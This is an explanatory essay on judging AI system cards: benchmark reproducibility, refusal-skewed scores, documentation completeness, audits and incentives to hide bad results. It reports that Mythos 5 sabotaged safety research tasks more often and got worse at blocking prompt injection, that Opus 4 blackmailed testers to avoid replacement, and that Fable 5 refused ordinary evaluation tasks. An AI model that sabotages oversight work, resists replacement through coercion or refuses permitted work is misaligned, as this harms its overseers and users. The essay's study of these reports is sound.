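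Ho and Berg largely defend the decision on Opus 4. They argue that a low benchmark score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. Models had exceeded human experts on most public biology benchmarks, so Anthropic had reason not to rule out the danger. This argument supports adding protections under uncertainty, but it gives much less support to leaving them out for Sonnet 4, a decision Anthropic justified with thresholds that readers couldn't interpret.

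Anthropic has since begun to publish more of its reasoning in separate documents. In its first Risk Report under the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic considers both its models' capabilities and its safeguards when assessing catastrophic risk. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it explains that it now rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low" because it is more uncertain after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A scorer checking how Anthropic reached its conclusions from its results should therefore read these reports as well as the card.

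### The Simula analysis of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined how far outsiders could check one detailed system card. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (July 2026) compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed the documents and did not test the models.

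The researchers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, others on very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. The researchers found similar practices across the industry. Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the questions used to test it. But it had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data that its earlier cards included.

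Outside testers were also hindered because Mythos 5 was not on public release and Fable 5 had safeguards that interfered with ordinary tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8 percent of its tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. When evaluators used the programming interface, Fable 5 refused these tasks outright unless they switched on that fallback, so they had to decide whether to count a refusal as a wrong answer.

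Whether refusals count as failures can reverse a ranking. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), GPT-5 beat Fable 5 on older text benchmarks when refusals counted as failures, but Fable 5 came out ahead when only answered questions counted. A model that refuses 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 720 of the other 800 right scores 72 percent on all the questions and 90 percent on those it answered. Without the refusals it could have scored anywhere from 72 to 92 percent, so if its developer reports 88 percent for a version without safeguards, an outsider can't confirm or refute the figure.

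Simula also criticizes how Anthropic presented bad news. In tests included in the card, the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at blocking prompt injection and handling self-harm risks. But in the launch post, Anthropic described the overall level of misaligned behavior as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8".

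Both statements can be true, because an average can hide a large change in one behavior. Suppose a developer tracks 20 bad behaviors. One rises from 1 to 7 percent and the others stay at 2 percent. The average rises only from 1.95 to 2.25 percent, so the developer could fairly call the two averages similar. Simula's summary is also incomplete, because it gives the sevenfold ratio without the rates. A rise from 0.1 to 0.7 percent would matter much less than a rise from 10 to 70 percent.

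Simula's last criticism is about a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly notifying users. In its June 11 corrections, Anthropic replaced the description of this safeguard with a description of a fallback to an Opus model. Someone who read the card on release day and someone who read it three days later could therefore disagree about this safeguard, with each correctly describing the version they read.

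### Complete reporting of an evaluation that may not be thorough

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public database of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For each benchmark, they count how many of 28 documentation items are available, such as its goals, scoring rules and known limitations.

A well-documented benchmark doesn't guarantee a result that others can repeat. For GPT-5, the 64 benchmarks with detailed records averaged 93 percent for completeness. But 202 of the model's 213 results lacked the limit on answer length, the temperature (which controls how random the answers are), or both. Both settings are needed to rerun a test. Some of them may appear in the original reports but be missing from the database.

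Reuel, Chim and colleagues warn that even a perfect completeness score shows only that an evaluation was adequately reported, not that it was thorough. They fear "safetywashing", in which developers use high completeness scores as evidence that their tests were good. To discourage this, they assign no grades, rankings or pass marks, though they admit they can't fully prevent the misreading. A depth score can be misread in the same way, probably more easily because it is a grade.

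Researchers could measure how serious the problem is by asking independent laboratories to retest a sample of claims at each depth grade. If claims that scored 3 held up no more often than claims that scored 1, depth would be a poor guide to reliability. Nobody can make this comparison from existing records, because only one party had reported results for 98.2 percent of the model-benchmark pairs in the database. Of the 181 groups in which several organizations had reported the same measure, 94 contained scores that differed by more than the 5 percent threshold. GPT-5's results on MATH-500, a mathematics test, ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 percent across three organizations, probably because they set up the test differently, so the range doesn't show that any of them made a mistake.

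### What auditors could check

An auditor with access to a developer's records could detect much of what a reader of its documents can't. In the phishing example, the auditor could find the software error in the third developer's logs and confirm that the second developer's experts had worked for two months.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose regular audits of AI developers. They argue that publishing more can't replace audits, because some details should stay confidential and others need an expert to interpret. For example, the public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is redacted, while the internal version has more detail on matters that could help attackers or reveal company secrets. An auditor could read both versions and report whether the redactions conceal a weakness.

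Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first level, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. At the second level, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. The fourth would allow auditors to rule out significant deception by the company.

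In December 2025, outside evaluators usually had no more access than an ordinary customer. Tests were one-off, so their results could go out of date with the next update. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

Audits can also fail. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and disclosure of financial ties. Some of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they may have an interest in the demand for audits. The proposal also leaves out gradual effects on society, such as people losing skills they no longer practice, so auditors would not check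 everything that a developer discloses about societal risk.

A scorer can record the level of any audit beside the depth grade. Adding the two would be a mistake, because a developer could then make up for an unverified claim by describing it at greater length.

### Gaming and the cost of candor

Once buyers or regulators use a depth score, developers have a reason to write documents that score well. The easiest way to do this is to describe existing tests more fully, which helps readers. The incentive becomes harmful when a developer replaces a month of improvised attacks with a fixed test that is weaker but easier to describe.

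There is little direct evidence that developers pad their cards to raise a score. The closest example is the rise in totals on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index after companies saw their initial scores, but that rise also reflects corrections and real disclosures. Developers also add text without evidence when nobody is scoring them, such as the copied risk sections on Hugging Face.

Dropping a caveat can also make evidence look stronger without affecting its grade. Stein-Perlman notes that, for Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic called its results on one biology benchmark too close to the ceiling to rule out danger. For Claude 4, it omitted this warning and reported only that the models were below the threshold.

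A scorer can look for both problems by comparing each card with the previous one. New text may contain a new result, a fuller description of an old test, or only an assurance. If fuller descriptions raise a developer's grade, the scorer should say so, because the underlying evidence hasn't changed.

Candor can attract bad publicity. Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4 card that the model had resorted to blackmail in a simulated company when it faced replacement. Green's *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral* puts the rate at 84 percent of test scenarios and describes global alarm nine months later. A reader who replied to Stein-Perlman complained instead that the card contained only a few lines on the subject. Anthropic later published a longer study, so the attention may have led to more disclosure in this case.

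Simula's criticism of Mythos 5 also relied on regressions that Anthropic had reported. A company that left out such results would have avoided the criticism. None of this shows that Anthropic lost customers, and Liang and colleagues found no drop in downloads when they gave models fuller cards. But companies still have an incentive to leave out bad results, so a depth scale should give an embarrassing result the same grade as a flattering one reported in equal detail.

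### Readers with different needs

Detail that helps a security engineer may be useless to a patient. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 people who use generative AI, 94 who build it and 56 who work on AI policy.

| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current transparency reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
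| Usefulness of system cards, out of 100, among those who know them | 69 | 80 | Not given |

The researchers recruited most of the policymakers through personal contacts, so that group's figures may not be typical. The gap between users and builders is still large. A system card can earn a 3 on every topic without reaching most of the model's users.

Users want some of what a good limitation statement contains. Smith and colleagues asked them to choose the three most useful kinds of information in different situations. In a low-stakes task, 12 percent chose limits on what the system should be used for, compared with 44 percent in a scenario about a health question. Sources, plain explanations and signs of how confident the system was were popular in both.

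Even specialists struggle with the volume of documentation. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) mainly covers what has changed because cards of more than 200 pages now appear so often, and it tells confused readers to ask an AI model for help. Reuel, Chim and colleagues offer two views of the same record. Researchers see which settings are missing, while other readers see a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

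Disclosure depth means how much a reader can learn from a document, so a scorer can check a depth grade by testing readers. Twenty security engineers and twenty patients could each read a model card for 15 minutes and then answer the same five questions, such as whether the model is safe to rely on for drug doses and how often it gets them wrong. If the engineers averaged four correct answers and the patients one, the scorer should report the card's grade as valid for engineers and add a lower grade for patients.
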